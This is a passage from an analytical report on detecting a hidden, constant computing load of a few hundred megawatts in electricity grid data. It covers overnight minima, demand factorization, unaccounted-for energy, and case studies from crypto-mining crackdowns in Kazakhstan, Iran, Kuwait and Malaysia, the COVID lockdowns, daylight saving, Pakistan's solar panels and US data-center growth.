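### The overnight minimum

Computers that run around the clock add as much to demand at 3:00 a.m. as at the evening peak, but they make up a larger share at 3:00 a.m. because total demand is lower. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026) put that month's highest hour of Texas demand at 91,134 MW and its lowest quarter-hour at 51,412 MW. An extra 300 MW would be 0.33 percent of the peak and 0.58 percent of the minimum.

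The minimum is also unaffected by much of what disturbs the peak. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the lowest quarter-hour in Texas rose by 1,876 MW, from the 38,820 MW in ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview January 2025* (2025) to the 40,696 MW in ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview January 2026* (2026). The peak fell by 1,910 MW over the same year, to 75,572 MW, which on its own would have suggested that demand was shrinking. If the whole rise in the minimum came from constant loads, those loads also added 1,876 MW to the peak, and other influences reduced it by almost 3,800 MW. Different weather could easily have done that, as could the miners and data centers that cut their consumption during the January 2026 storm.

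The minimum is still a single quarter-hour reading, and a milder night or a public holiday can move it by hundreds of megawatts. A searcher would do better to average the residuals from, say, 2:00 to 4:00 over many nights. Fixed night hours also avoid a problem on grids with many solar panels, where the lowest net demand can occur in daylight. Britain's minimum for July 2026, for example, came on a day of very high solar output, so it reflects sunshine more than any constant load.

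Ordinary errors are also smaller at night, by about half on the August day in Texas that Enverus measured, and rooftop solar adds no drift after dark. Suppose that in the British example the standard deviation of the nightly errors were 250 MW instead of 500, and the uncertainty about drift were 150 MW instead of 250. The 90-day threshold would fall from 960 to about 570 MW. Most of that reduction depends on the lower uncertainty about drift, which overnight charging of electric cars could raise. The same proportional reduction in a 5 GW zone would lower the threshold from 230 to about 140 MW, or from 150 to about 90 MW after subtracting the other zones' average.

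Analysts can compare hours, as they can zones, by subtracting night demand from day demand. This would help to find computers that run only at night, but not those that run constantly, because a constant load adds equally to both figures and cancels out. A constant load shows only in the level of night demand, which many other things also raise, including refrigeration, water pumps, factories on continuous shifts and declared data centers.

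### Splitting national demand by its daily shape

A more ambitious approach uses the whole daily demand curve to work out who is using the electricity. Homes, offices and factories use power at different times, so a statistical method might separate their demand without meter readings from individual customers. Koechlin and colleagues tried this with hourly demand for all of Italy.

Their method first divides each day's 24-hour curve by the day's total consumption, which leaves only its shape. It then treats each shape as a mixture of a few basic shapes, which may be more or less prominent on different days:

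X ≈ C × S

Each row of *X* is the shape of one day, *S* contains the basic shapes, and *C* gives the share of each basic shape in each day. No entry may be negative, so this is called non-negative matrix factorization. On its own, it has many solutions that fit about equally well, and a basic shape need not correspond to homes or factories.

To guide the method, Koechlin and colleagues added a constraint based on what the grid operator already knew, namely each sector's annual consumption and three monthly indicators of how household, industrial and service consumption changed over the year. Together these give an estimate of each sector's consumption in each month. The constraint is

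B × C × A = Y

Matrix *B* converts the daily shares into energy and adds them up by month, *A* assigns each basic shape to a sector, and *Y* holds the known monthly estimates. The algorithm penalizes solutions that depart from *Y*, so it favors shapes that fit both the daily curves and the monthly accounts.

Four patterns of variation explained about 97 percent of the differences between days in 2021 and 2022, which pointed to five basic shapes. Koechlin and colleagues assigned two to households, two to services and one to industry. They ran the algorithm from 1,000 random starting points and averaged the 271 best solutions. The industry results were very similar across these solutions, with a sharp rise from 5:00 and peaks at 9:00, 16:00 and 20:00. The results for households and services varied much more, particularly on weekends and Mondays.

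For the test, Koechlin and colleagues used the shapes from 2021 and 2022 to divide up 2023 demand without any sector data for that year. They then compared the monthly results and two forecasts with the operator's indicators. One forecast repeated the previous year's values, and the other used the Holt-Winters method, which extends the seasonal pattern of past months. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

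| Sector | Factorization | Holt-Winters | Previous year repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.914 |
| Industry | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| Services | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.912 |

The factorization did slightly better than Holt-Winters for industry and slightly worse for the other two sectors. Holt-Winters does not use the hourly curve, so its similar results show that knowing the usual seasonal pattern is enough to get most of this accuracy. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well the factorization would detect something new. Koechlin and colleagues had no hourly or daily measurements of the sectors to check the finer results against.

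The correlations are even less informative about a constant load, because correlation does not depend on the level of a series. If the method overstated household consumption by 300 MW in every month of 2023, its score of 0.951 would not change.

No analysis of total demand can distinguish a constant hidden load from an equal, constant increase in industrial consumption. Suppose industry draws 10 GW at night and 14 GW by day, and a hidden computation adds 300 MW in every hour. The totals are 10.3 and 14.3 GW, the same as if there were no computation and industry drew 300 MW more in every hour. The Italian method avoids this problem for the known sectors by using their monthly consumption, but nobody has such a record for a hidden load.

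The method would probably assign the computers' load to existing sectors, because it has only five shapes and in most solutions one of the service shapes was already fairly constant over the day. The computers would also change the demand curve only slightly. On a system with an average load of 30 GW and a peak of 38 GW, another 300 MW of constant load would lower the ratio of peak to average from 1.267 to 1.264.

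The sector consumption figures that guided the method could also conceal a load. Grid demand includes network losses but the sectors' recorded consumption does not, so Koechlin and colleagues scaled up the sector figures to match the grid total. The same adjustment would absorb any electricity that customers used without a meter, so a search for unmetered use has to examine the gap between grid demand and recorded consumption before scaling.

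### Unaccounted-for energy

Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, calculates that gap for each local distribution network. AEMO's *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022) gives a simple example. A network receives 100 kWh from the transmission grid, 9 kWh goes to a neighboring network, and customers' meters account for 90 kWh after an allowance for losses:

100 − 9 − 90 = 1 kWh of unaccounted-for energy

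The allowance is a loss factor. If a meter records 9 kWh and the factor is 1.01, AEMO counts 9.09 kWh. ERCOT makes a similar calculation for Texas in every settlement interval, subtracting customers' load and estimated losses from total generation. Its *UFE Analysis Reports* give the annual results as a share of load.

The next table applies AEMO's formula to an invented network and adds 100 MW of computers. It leaves out the small extra losses the computers would cause.

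| | Power received (MW) | Passed to a neighbor (MW) | Metered use with losses (MW) | Unaccounted for (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the computers | 3,000 | 200 | 2,770 | 30 |
| Computers on ordinary meters | 3,100 | 200 | 2,870 | 30 |
| Computers that bypass the meters | 3,100 | 200 | 2,770 | 130 |

Computers that bypass their meters more than quadruple the unaccounted-for energy, while computers on ordinary meters leave it unchanged. This test can therefore find stolen electricity, including electricity used by illegal cryptocurrency miners, but not computers whose owners pay the bill.

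For detecting unmetered use, the test has an advantage over demand forecasts. A heat wave raises both the power a network receives and the consumption its meters record, so most of the effect cancels without a weather model. Growth in electric cars or heat pumps cancels in the same way. The remaining noise comes from errors in the meters and the loss factors.

That noise can be large. In a worked example for Energex, the network that serves the Brisbane area, AEMO shows 14.0 MWh of unaccounted-for energy in one five-minute interval, when loss-adjusted metered consumption was 196.5 MWh. The gap is equivalent to 168 MW, or 7.1 percent of consumption. One interval is weak evidence of the average, but it shows that a gap this large can occur without anyone having identified a hidden load. The gap can also be negative. AEMO lists theft as only one possible cause, along with faulty meters, poor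 estimates for devices that have no meter, errors in splitting meter readings into five-minute intervals, and incorrect loss factors.

Loss factors matter most on a large grid. AEMO's *Loss factors and regional boundaries* puts losses at about 10 percent of the electricity transported between power stations and customers. At that rate, a 100 GW grid would lose 10 GW, and underestimating those losses by 3 percent would leave 300 MW unaccounted for, as much as a million computers bypassing their meters would. This has happened on some scale in Texas, where unaccounted-for energy was higher in 2016 than in 2015. ERCOT's *PWG Meeting Notes* (2017) record the explanation that transmission loss factors were the main reason.

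If an error in a loss factor is constant, a searcher can allow for it by looking for changes in unaccounted-for energy instead of its level. AEMO fixes the factors for a year at a time, so a jump when new factors take effect should be less suspicious than one in the middle of the year. But the error changes with load, because losses in a wire rise with the square of the current. A network that loses 300 MW on a normal day would lose about 432 MW if its load rose by 20 percent, whereas a fixed loss factor would allow for only 360 MW. The other 72 MW would appear as unaccounted-for energy, and on a hot afternoon it could look like theft. Comparing nights with similar loads avoids much of this error.

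Late meter readings also change the figures. Some Australian customers still have meters that must be read in person, and AEMO uses estimates until those readings arrive. In AEMO's *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports*, the file published on August 21, 2026, covers trading weeks 25 to 28, so its latest data were about six weeks old. Revised figures published the same day cover the last four weeks of 2025, nearly eight months earlier. A searcher who acted on the first version might be investigating an estimate that a later meter reading corrected.

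AEMO has some of the tools that such a search would need. Under its *UFE reporting guidelines consultation final report*, AEMO benchmarks each local network's unaccounted-for energy (UFE) with a weekly median, an average, and upper and lower limits. These benchmarks act as a noise floor, and a network that stays above its upper limit for several weeks deserves investigation. AEMO also wants better data. Its *Strengthening Metering Compliance and Improving UFE Allocation Fairness* (September 2025) proposes a rule change to tighten compliance with metering rules and share the cost of UFE more fairly.

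For computers on ordinary meters, the remaining evidence is in each customer's account records. The California homes averaged 1.05 kilowatts, or about 756 kWh in a 30-day month. A 300-watt computer running constantly would add 216 kWh, or 29 percent. The utility could easily see that increase but could not tell its cause from the bill, since an electric car driven about 700 miles a month would add roughly the same amount. Hourly readings would usually rule out the car, which draws several kilowatts for a few hours at a time, but a dehumidifier or pump that draws 300 watts all day would look just like the computer.

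## Testing the threshold on known changes in demand

The detection thresholds calculated for Britain depend on assumed values for daily error and drift. We can check these thresholds against past changes in demand if we know something about the causes. The table restates the thresholds as shares of average demand to provide a rough guide for other grids.

| Period tested | Without drift | With uncertain drift |
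|---|---|---|
| One half-hour | 11.7% | 12.2% |
| Three days | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| One week | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 90 days | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| One year | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The middle column suits a change with a known date, because the searcher can fit the baseline to the weeks just before it. The right-hand column suits a change that could have begun at any time.

### Kazakhstan's extra growth in 2021

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest public parallel to a large hidden computation. It uses a lot of electricity and can run almost anywhere, and miners who lack a license or steal power have reason to hide it.

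Kazakhstan used 113.89 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) in 2021, 6.1 percent more than in 2020, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Amendments in the field of electric power industry, construction of generating plants* (2022). Growth had previously averaged 2 percent a year. Use in 2021 exceeded that trend by 4.4 TWh, an average of 500 MW, or 3.9 percent of the country's average load of 13.0 GW. The one-year threshold of 3.5 percent would be about 455 MW. The excess was only slightly larger, but someone with only the annual totals would probably have noticed it.

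Officials noticed the growth before the year was over. The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry* (2021) reports that the vice minister of energy described abnormal growth of about 8 percent over ten months, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW. The ministry compared this with the usual 1 to 2 percent and linked the increase to miners, mainly unregistered ones. This overstated the miners' share because it included ordinary growth. Subtracting that leaves about 730 to 850 MW.

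The ministry also had information beyond the demand totals. Data Center Dynamics (2021) reported that the country's 50 registered miners drew around 600 MW. The *Operational Report* of KEGOC, the national grid operator, put miners' consumption in 2021 at more than 1,000 MW, excluding illegal mining. The figures differ, but either is large enough to explain much of the excess. Researchers at Cambridge had estimated that Kazakhstan's share of world Bitcoin mining rose from 6 percent in January to 18 percent later in the year, as China drove its miners out.

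KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) reports that annual demand grew by 1.9 percent in 2019 and 2 percent in 2020. Demand had not dipped in 2020 and so had little to recover from, which counts against the obvious alternative explanation of an economic rebound after the pandemic.

The regional figures are harder to reconcile with the official account. Demand in the southern zone grew by 12 percent in 2021. If 2 percent was normal there too, the excess was about 260 MW, or 9 percent of the zone's load and half of the national excess. Someone with zonal data could have seen this much more easily than the national change. Yet the 34 illegal mining sites that inspectors shut down over three days in February 2022 were all in four regions outside the southern zone. The sites had a combined capacity of 202 MW, according to the Government of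 Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. Inspectors may have started elsewhere, or some of the southern growth may have had another cause.

Restrictions on the miners provide a second test. KEGOC withheld 83 million kWh from them in October 2021, 202 million in November and 200 million in December, or an average of about 110, 280 and 270 MW. It later raised the limit to 380 MW. If mining had caused the growth, demand should have fallen in 2022. It fell by 946 million kWh, or 0.8 percent.

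KEGOC's *Annual Report 2022* gives a different reason for much of that fall. It lists the large industrial customers whose consumption changed most. Together they used 559 million kWh less than in 2021, equal to 59 percent of the national decline. Demand in the southern zone, where the unusual growth had been strongest, rose another 1.1 percent. The fall in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about mining, even though the government imposed the restrictions and knew their dates.

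The illegal sites that inspectors closed averaged about 6 MW each. They were dispersed across a very large country, but each drew about as much power as a small factory, so a local utility could have found one from its own records.

### Iran during the internet shutdowns

During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran cut most of its internet access. The London-based news outlet Iran International reported that national power consumption fell by 2,400 MW, and that the state utility Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline. A mining machine cannot submit its work without a connection, so there is no reason to keep it running.

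The figures work out to 2.7 kilowatts per machine, within the range of 2.5 to 3 kilowatts that Kazakhstan's energy minister gave for a typical model. This agreement would mean little if Tavanir estimated the number of machines by dividing the fall in demand by the draw of one machine.

Tavanir estimated that all cryptocurrency mining in Iran used nearly 2,000 MW, or about 5 percent of consumption. If that is right, at least 400 MW of the fall had some other cause. The war is an obvious candidate, because closed offices and workshops use less electricity. Iran International's *Blackouts return to Iran as post-war strain exposes grid failures* (2025) reports that the grid held up while much of the country was shut down, and that blackouts returned within days of the war's end.

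The timing of the shutdown could separate the two causes. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks internet outages, recorded disruptions from June 13, a near-total shutdown from 12:50 UTC on June 18, a partial return early on June 21 and full service on June 25. By June 18 the country had been at war for five days. Closed businesses could easily explain a gradual decline in demand from June 13, but they would be an unlikely cause of a 2,400 MW drop within an hour of the cutoff. If the shutdown caused the drop, demand should also have started to recover on June 21, before the war ended. Hourly demand data for those two weeks would be far better evidence than Tavanir's single figure.

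The near-total shutdown lasted about two and a half days. For a three-day average, the British threshold without drift is 5.3 percent of demand. Tavanir's estimate of mining implies average consumption of about 40 GW, which would put the threshold at 2,100 MW, slightly below the reported fall. But air conditioning raises Iranian demand well above the average in June. At the 62 GW that Tavanir reported in an earlier June, the threshold would be 3,300 MW. It is therefore uncertain whether the fall would have stood out even to someone who knew when the internet went down.

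That earlier June also shows that a large residual can be hard to explain. Demand exceeded 64,000 MW, 9,800 MW more than a year before, even though industry was using less. This 18 percent increase exceeds every threshold in the table, so something had certainly changed. Iran International's *Iran's New Record High Electricity Consumption Hard To Explain* reports that officials blamed heat and illegal mining, but adds that heat waves in June were nothing new.

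Mining could have accounted for only a small part of the increase. Fortune (2021) reported that Iran's 50 licensed mining centers drew 209 MW and that 85 percent of mining was unlicensed. If the 85 percent is a share of the electricity used for mining, all mining together drew about 1,400 MW, one seventh of the increase.

Iran shut down its internet for much longer in 2026, from February 28 to May 26, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). On a 40 GW grid, the 90-day threshold with drift would be about 1,450 MW, so a 2,000 MW drop in mining load should have been detectable. The review covers online commentary and gives no electricity figures. The result would also be harder to interpret than in 2025, because Iran switches from heating to air conditioning during those three months. Some miners may have stayed online through Starlink satellite terminals,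 which a deputy minister said the government could not block without cutting the electricity.

Combs (2026) reported in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that twelve days after the shutdown ended, Iranian authorities were again warning that illegal mining burdened the grid and offering rewards for tips. In 2021 they had used spies to find machines hidden in homes and mosques. Evidently they cannot locate the machines from the national demand total.

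### Homes in Kuwait and Malaysia

Kuwait's electricity ministry instead found crypto miners by comparing individual homes' smart-meter readings with typical household consumption, then cut power to the homes it confirmed were mining, according to The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown*.

The main operation took place in April 2025 in Al-Wafrah, in the far south of Kuwait. The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025) reports that about 100 homes there were used for mining and that some consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. It reports that the area's consumption fell by 55 percent after the operation, while Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) puts the drop at 60 percent.

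These numbers are at least consistent with each other. If all 100 homes used 20 times the normal amount, the operation removed demand equal to that of 1,900 ordinary homes. If that was 55 percent of the total, the remaining demand equaled that of about 1,550 ordinary homes, which is plausible for a small settlement with farms. Assuming an ordinary home there averages 5 kW, the operation removed at most 9.5 MW.

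A load of that size would be too small to detect in national data, since even on a 5 GW grid it would be 0.2 percent of demand. The drop was clear in the area's own data. With the 6.5 percent error that Californian researchers measured for groups of more than about 1,000 homes, the smallest change detectable in a single hour is 23 percent, less than half the drop Kuwait recorded. Weather probably doesn't explain the drop, because Kuwait gets hotter in late April and air conditioning pushes demand up.

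The ministry's method would be much less effective at detecting the million home computers. A Kuwaiti home that used 20 times the normal amount of electricity was 1,900 percent above normal. A 300-watt computer would add 29 percent to the average Californian home's consumption and only 6 percent to that of a home that averages 5 kilowatts, so the meter readings would look ordinary.

Malaysia's miners mostly stole their power. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises where miners were stealing electricity and lost more than $1 billion to them between 2020 and August 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh, $1 billion would buy 10 TWh, which is an average of 200 MW over the period. That averages about 15 kW per premises, enough for five or six mining machines.

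This mining case is the closest in total size to the million home computers, and the most dispersed. It lasted more than five years. Because the miners bypassed their meters, the stolen electricity would have appeared as unaccounted-for energy, unlike the electricity used by a load whose owners paid their bills.

### The lockdowns of 2020

The lockdowns were a much larger change, and their start dates were public. The International Energy Agency estimated in its *Global Energy Review 2020* that full lockdowns cut electricity demand by 20 percent or more in several countries. On a grid of Britain's size that is over 5 GW, well above the 3.1 GW threshold for a single half-hour. By this calculation, an operator would have seen such a fall on the first day.

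Demand fell less in Texas. Using a backcast, ERCOT found that weekly energy use fell by about 2 percent, or about 800 MW if load averaged 40 GW that spring. Without drift, the British threshold is 4.0 percent for one week and falls to 2 percent only after 35 days. A searcher who had only total consumption and knew the start date would therefore have needed about five weeks of data to distinguish the fall from ordinary error. If the searcher did not know the date, a year of data would not have been enough.

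ERCOT could say more because the change in demand varied distinctively over the day. Morning demand fell by 6 to 10 percent, which exceeds the one-week threshold, but anyone who watched only the daily peak would have missed the lockdown in Texas.

By June, knowing the start date was less useful. New England's load had first dropped below the operator's frozen baseline, but other changes had since accumulated and pushed it above.

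The effect was even less clear nearly a year after the first lockdowns. PJM estimated that weekday peaks were down 1 percent, or roughly 1,500 MW. This is far below the 3.5 percent one-year threshold with drift, so PJM had good reason to be cautious.

### A half-percent change from daylight saving time

In 2007 the United States extended daylight saving time by three weeks in spring and one week in autumn. Congress asked the Department of Energy whether this saved electricity. Belzer, Hadley and Chin (2008), in *Impact of Extended Daylight Saving Time on National Energy Consumption*, estimated that it saved 1.24 TWh over the four added weeks, plus or minus 40 percent at 95 percent confidence. The saving averaged about 1,850 MW, or just under half a percent of demand.

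The margin of error implies a standard error of about 0.09 percent of demand. Multiplying by 3.61 gives a smallest detectable change of 0.34 percent, which is surprisingly small for four weeks of data because it is a tenth of the 90-day threshold for Britain with drift.

Moving the clock forward makes mornings darker and evenings lighter, so it should raise electricity use for an hour or two after people get up and lower it for a few hours around sunset. Use should hardly change during the rest of the day, so Belzer and colleagues could treat those hours as a baseline.

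Their simpler method estimated the effect of daylight saving without a weather model. For each hour, they divided average load in the spring weeks of 2007 by average load in the same weeks of 2006. They then drew a straight line across each affected period, 6:00 to 9:00 and 16:00 to 22:00, connecting the ratios on either side. They counted the difference between the actual ratio and the line as the effect of daylight saving. Growth and warmer weather change the ratio over the whole day, so they have little effect on this difference. Data from 67 utilities gave a saving of 1.29 TWh, very close to the result of the statistical models.

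Those models covered up to 35 utilities and adjusted for growth, season, day of the week and temperature. In the Boston area, where load averaged almost 3 GW, consumption rose by 1.2 percent during the affected morning hours and fell by 2.9 percent during the affected evening hours. The drop reached 6.7 percent between 18:00 and 19:00.

Belzer and colleagues also estimated the Boston effect from whole-day totals, which allows a direct comparison of the two approaches.

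| Boston, spring 2007 | Affected hours only | Whole-day totals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in daily use | −0.58% | −0.8% |
| Standard error | 0.16% | 0.6% |
| Smallest detectable change | 0.58% | 2.2% |
| The same in MW | 17 | about 65 |

Knowing which hours to examine made the test almost four times as sensitive. With whole-day totals, the saving was barely larger than its standard error, too small to distinguish from zero.

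The Boston model also provides a check on the averaging formula. Its typical daily error was 1.19 percent, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent, and the correlation between one day's error and the next was 0.36. The British example used 1.9 percent and 0.5, which were somewhat pessimistic assumptions for a baseline that uses recorded weather. With Boston's values and 21 days of data, the formula gives a standard error of 0.47 percent, about a fifth below the model's actual standard error of 0.6 percent. The difference probably arose because the model had to estimate the effects of growth, season and temperature from the same few months of data.

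Pooling data from many utilities also helped. In spring, evening consumption fell at all 35 utilities, but the fall exceeded 2.33 standard errors, the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, at fewer than half of them. An analyst with data from only one utility would probably have reported nothing unusual.

When Belzer and colleagues let the effect extend over all 24 hours, the estimated national saving more than doubled, to 1.1 percent. They rejected this result, although it was statistically significant, because it seemed to include a reduction in heating caused by warmer weather. In some areas, the last weeks of March had been 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer in 2007 than in 2006. They expected the shift in temperatures relative to the clock to raise consumption only in the very late afternoon, the evening and the early morning. At several utilities, however, the estimated effect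 began in mid-afternoon, which suggested that it came from the warmer weather and not the clock change. Someone looking for a hidden load could make the opposite mistake, attributing an increase in demand caused by weather to the load, and would have no comparable theory of what pattern to expect.

Other researchers have disputed whether daylight saving reduces electricity use at all. The Alliance to Save Energy's *Daylight Saving Time* contrasts the 2008 result with studies in Indiana and Australia that found no saving. Power Magazine reports that a federal study in 1975 found a reduction of 1 percent, twice the 2008 result, but that a review by the National Bureau of Standards the next year found no significant saving. Effects this small are hard to establish even when researchers know the date of the change and which hours to check.

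The method that worked in Boston could find computers that ran only at night on a known schedule, but it would miss computers that ran constantly, because any comparison between hours cancels out a load that is the same in both.

### Pakistan's uncounted solar panels

A gradual change can become large before official figures include it, as the growth of solar power did in Pakistan. The energy think tank Ember counted about 17 GW of solar panels imported into the country in 2024 alone. The government's records of customers who sell surplus solar power to the grid showed only 4.1 GW of capacity at the end of that year, after several years of growth.

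Not every imported panel was on a roof by then, and the import figure includes panels for farms and factories. But if 13 GW of uncounted panels were in use and produced a sixth of their rated output on average, they would have supplied about 2.2 GW. If load on the national grid averaged 15 GW, the panels' output would equal nearly 15 percent of it, four times the one-year threshold.

The calculation therefore predicts that the grid operator would have seen net demand fall below a frozen baseline. The shortfall alone would not have revealed its cause, because high electricity prices and a weak economy also reduce what customers buy from the grid. Its midday shape points to solar panels, but the number of panels came from trade data. Customs records include imported equipment whether or not its owner later registers it with a utility.

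A hidden computing load would be harder to recognize because it runs around the clock and doesn't cause a midday dip in demand. Trade records could still help, since computing hardware is also traded internationally.

### What dates, switch-offs and outside information contribute

The next table compares the cases. The figures for Kuwait, Texas and Pakistan depend on the assumptions given above.

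| Case | Change (MW) | Share of demand | Date known | Data that showed it | Time needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | +500 | 3.9% | No | National totals | About 10 months | 3.5% |
| Iran, June 2025 | −2,400 | 4 to 6% | Yes | National demand | Days | 5.3% |
| Al-Wafrah, Kuwait | Up to −9.5 | 55% of the area | Yes | Home meters, then area load | About a week | 23% |
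| Texas lockdown | −800 | 2% | Yes | Backcast | Weeks | 4.0% in one week |
| US daylight saving | −1,850 | 0.5% | Yes | Hourly utility loads | 4 weeks of data | 0.34% |
| Pakistan's solar panels | −2,200 | 15% | No | Panel imports | Years | 3.5% |

Knowing the date of a change lowers the detection threshold by about a third compared with checking every day for a year, because the searcher runs only one test. It also lets the searcher use a fresh baseline that has drifted little, although this advantage shrinks as time passes, as New England's operator found in the summer of 2020.

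When a load is switched off suddenly, the date of the change is known even if nobody knows when the load began. Kazakhstan's miners arrived over many months, but a government can cut them all off in one day and measure the change in demand. For the test to be convincing, nothing else that affects demand should change at the same time, and demand should recover when service returns. Iran's shutdown in 2025 did not meet the first condition. An authority that suspected a hidden computation could design a cleaner test, for example by interrupting internet service in one region at a time, for a few hours in mild weather. Computers that must exchange data constantly would stop, but a computation that ran at a single site or saved its results to send later might continue.

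Fortune (2022) compared an outage in Kazakhstan with an earlier one in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where outsiders had known there were many miners but were unsure how much they produced. Analysts can roughly measure worldwide mining from Bitcoin's public records without relying on any grid operator. Most other computations leave no such public record.

The causes were identified mainly from outside information: a register of miners in Kazakhstan, household meters in Kuwait, informants in Iran and trade data in Pakistan. The demand total alone did not show in any of these cases that computers, or solar panels, were responsible. Officials who already suspected mining looked at the total and found a change of about the right size, which is much easier than working out the cause of an unexplained residual.

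### Cases that nobody noticed

A list of known cases leaves out every load that escaped detection. Suppose that 20 countries each had 300 MW of hidden computing and that two of them found it. The public record would contain the two successes and none of the 18 failures, and a reader might conclude that such loads are easy to find.

The mining cases also had unusual features that made them easier to notice. Kazakhstan, Iran and Kuwait were all short of electricity, so officials had a strong reason to find out who was using it. A country with plenty of spare capacity might have sold the miners power without investigating. Miners also tend to use machines that draw nearly 3 kilowatts and to put many of them in one building, and none of the cases involved ordinary customers each adding 300 watts.

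Shortages also inflate mining's role in the record, because they give officials a reason to blame miners for problems that have other causes. KEGOC, which had been rationing miners' electricity for months, listed power plant faults ahead of growth in demand when it explained the shortage, and it did not attribute the January 2022 blackout to miners. Mining may therefore have contributed less to some of the recorded changes than it appears, or nothing.

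A fairer test would use loads whose size the tester controls. An analyst could take files of past demand data covering several years, add an artificial 300 MW load to some of them, starting on a randomly chosen date in each, and give all the files to a colleague who does not know which were altered. The detection rate would be the share of altered files that the colleague flagged, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of unaltered files flagged.

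## How data-center growth since 2023 affects detection

Declared data centers provide an approximate test of whether system-level data can reveal a large computing load. They add thousands of megawatts to demand, mostly around the clock, and utilities meter what they draw. A searcher can look for their growth in system-level data alone, then check the result against the meters. But the same growth makes the baseline less certain, because a wrong assumption about declared data centers leaves the same residual as a hidden load.

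### How much electricity data centers use

In Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average load of 21.9 GW and 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. An earlier report from the lab had put the 2023 share at 4.4 percent, according to RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab*. The newer report slightly lowered the figures for past years, so growth from 2023 to 2024 was probably a little faster than the two percentages suggest. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, an average load of 74 GW.

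*Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, estimates that data centers use 4 to 5 percent of U.S. electricity and projects that they will use 9 to 17 percent by 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, which adds about 8 GW of average load.

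None of these figures comes from grid demand. Smith and colleagues build theirs from equipment:

electricity = devices installed × average power per device × hours × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling. The number of devices comes from market researchers' shipment data, which change even for past years. Lower reported chip shipments for 2023 and 2024 were one of the main reasons for the revision. The power per device is also uncertain. When Smith and colleagues assumed that AI servers answering users' requests idle at 30 percent of rated power instead of 20, and do correspondingly more work, their 2030 figure for the same machines rose from 649 to 782 TWh, an average of 15 GW more.

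EPRI instead starts from each state's operating, unfinished and announced data centers. Estimates depend heavily on methods and definitions. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) cites published estimates of worldwide use in 2020 that range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. Even a 10 percent error in the US figure for 2024 would be 2.2 GW, seven times the draw of the million home computers. A searcher therefore needs metered data on declared data centers rather than national estimates.

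### What utilities metered in PJM

In May 2026, PJM (2026) published its first comparison of forecast and observed data-center load. The observed figures come from the utilities, and the forecast figures come from PJM's long-term forecast for 2025.

| Zone, July 2025 peak | Forecast (MW) | Observed (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +593 |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | −35 |
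| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago) | 546 | 623 | +77 |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −34 |
| Four other zones | 169 | Not available | – |
| Total | 7,735 | 8,167 | – |

Dominion had 68 percent of the observed load. The forecast total covers eight zones and the observed total only four, so the two are not directly comparable. PJM withheld Baltimore's figure because it would have revealed a single customer's consumption, and PJM had no historical data for the other three zones. One cooperative's data are also missing from the Dominion zone. In the four zones with both figures, observed load was 601 MW, or 7.9 percent, above the forecast.

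In *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026), a PJM planner cautions that the comparison may include more than data centers. The forecasts cover "large loads", a category that can include factories.

The observed 8,167 MW is about 5 percent of PJM's normal summer peak. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory had an average load of 82 percent of their peak in 2024. At that ratio, the observed data centers averaged about 6,700 MW, or 6.7 percent of PJM's average demand in August 2025. This is above the 90-day threshold of 3.6 percent, so a searcher whose baseline contained no data centers should have been able to detect them.

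Detecting one year's growth is much harder. If these data centers grew by 17 percent, the worldwide rate, they added about 970 MW in a year, or 1 percent of PJM's demand. At that rate, the added load would take almost three years to reach the 90-day threshold, and drift would build up in the meantime.

### Looking for the growth in demand data

PJM's total demand hid data-center growth for years. *In Dominion, the needs of Data Centers Drive Demand*, by the grid-data company Grid Status, reports that PJM's record summer peak dates from 2006. Through 2023, no summer peak since 2013 had been among the ten highest. In the Dominion zone, the 30 highest summer peaks had all occurred since 2022. Demand around Chicago was falling, according to Grid Status' *West Texas and Northern Virginia, Harbingers of Load Growth* (2024), so it offset part of Virginia's growth in PJM's total.

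More recently, total demand has grown too fast for data centers alone to explain. PJM's average demand was 8.4 GW higher in August 2026 than in August 2025. The observed data centers would have had to more than double their demand in a year to account for all of that increase.

Zone-level data give a clearer result. The blog post *Virginia Data Centers* (jgkramer, 2024) uses public EIA data to compare each month's demand with demand in the same month a year earlier. Over 53 months, demand in the Dominion zone grew by an average of 3.9 percent a year, while the average in four neighboring areas ranged from −1.0 to +0.5 percent.

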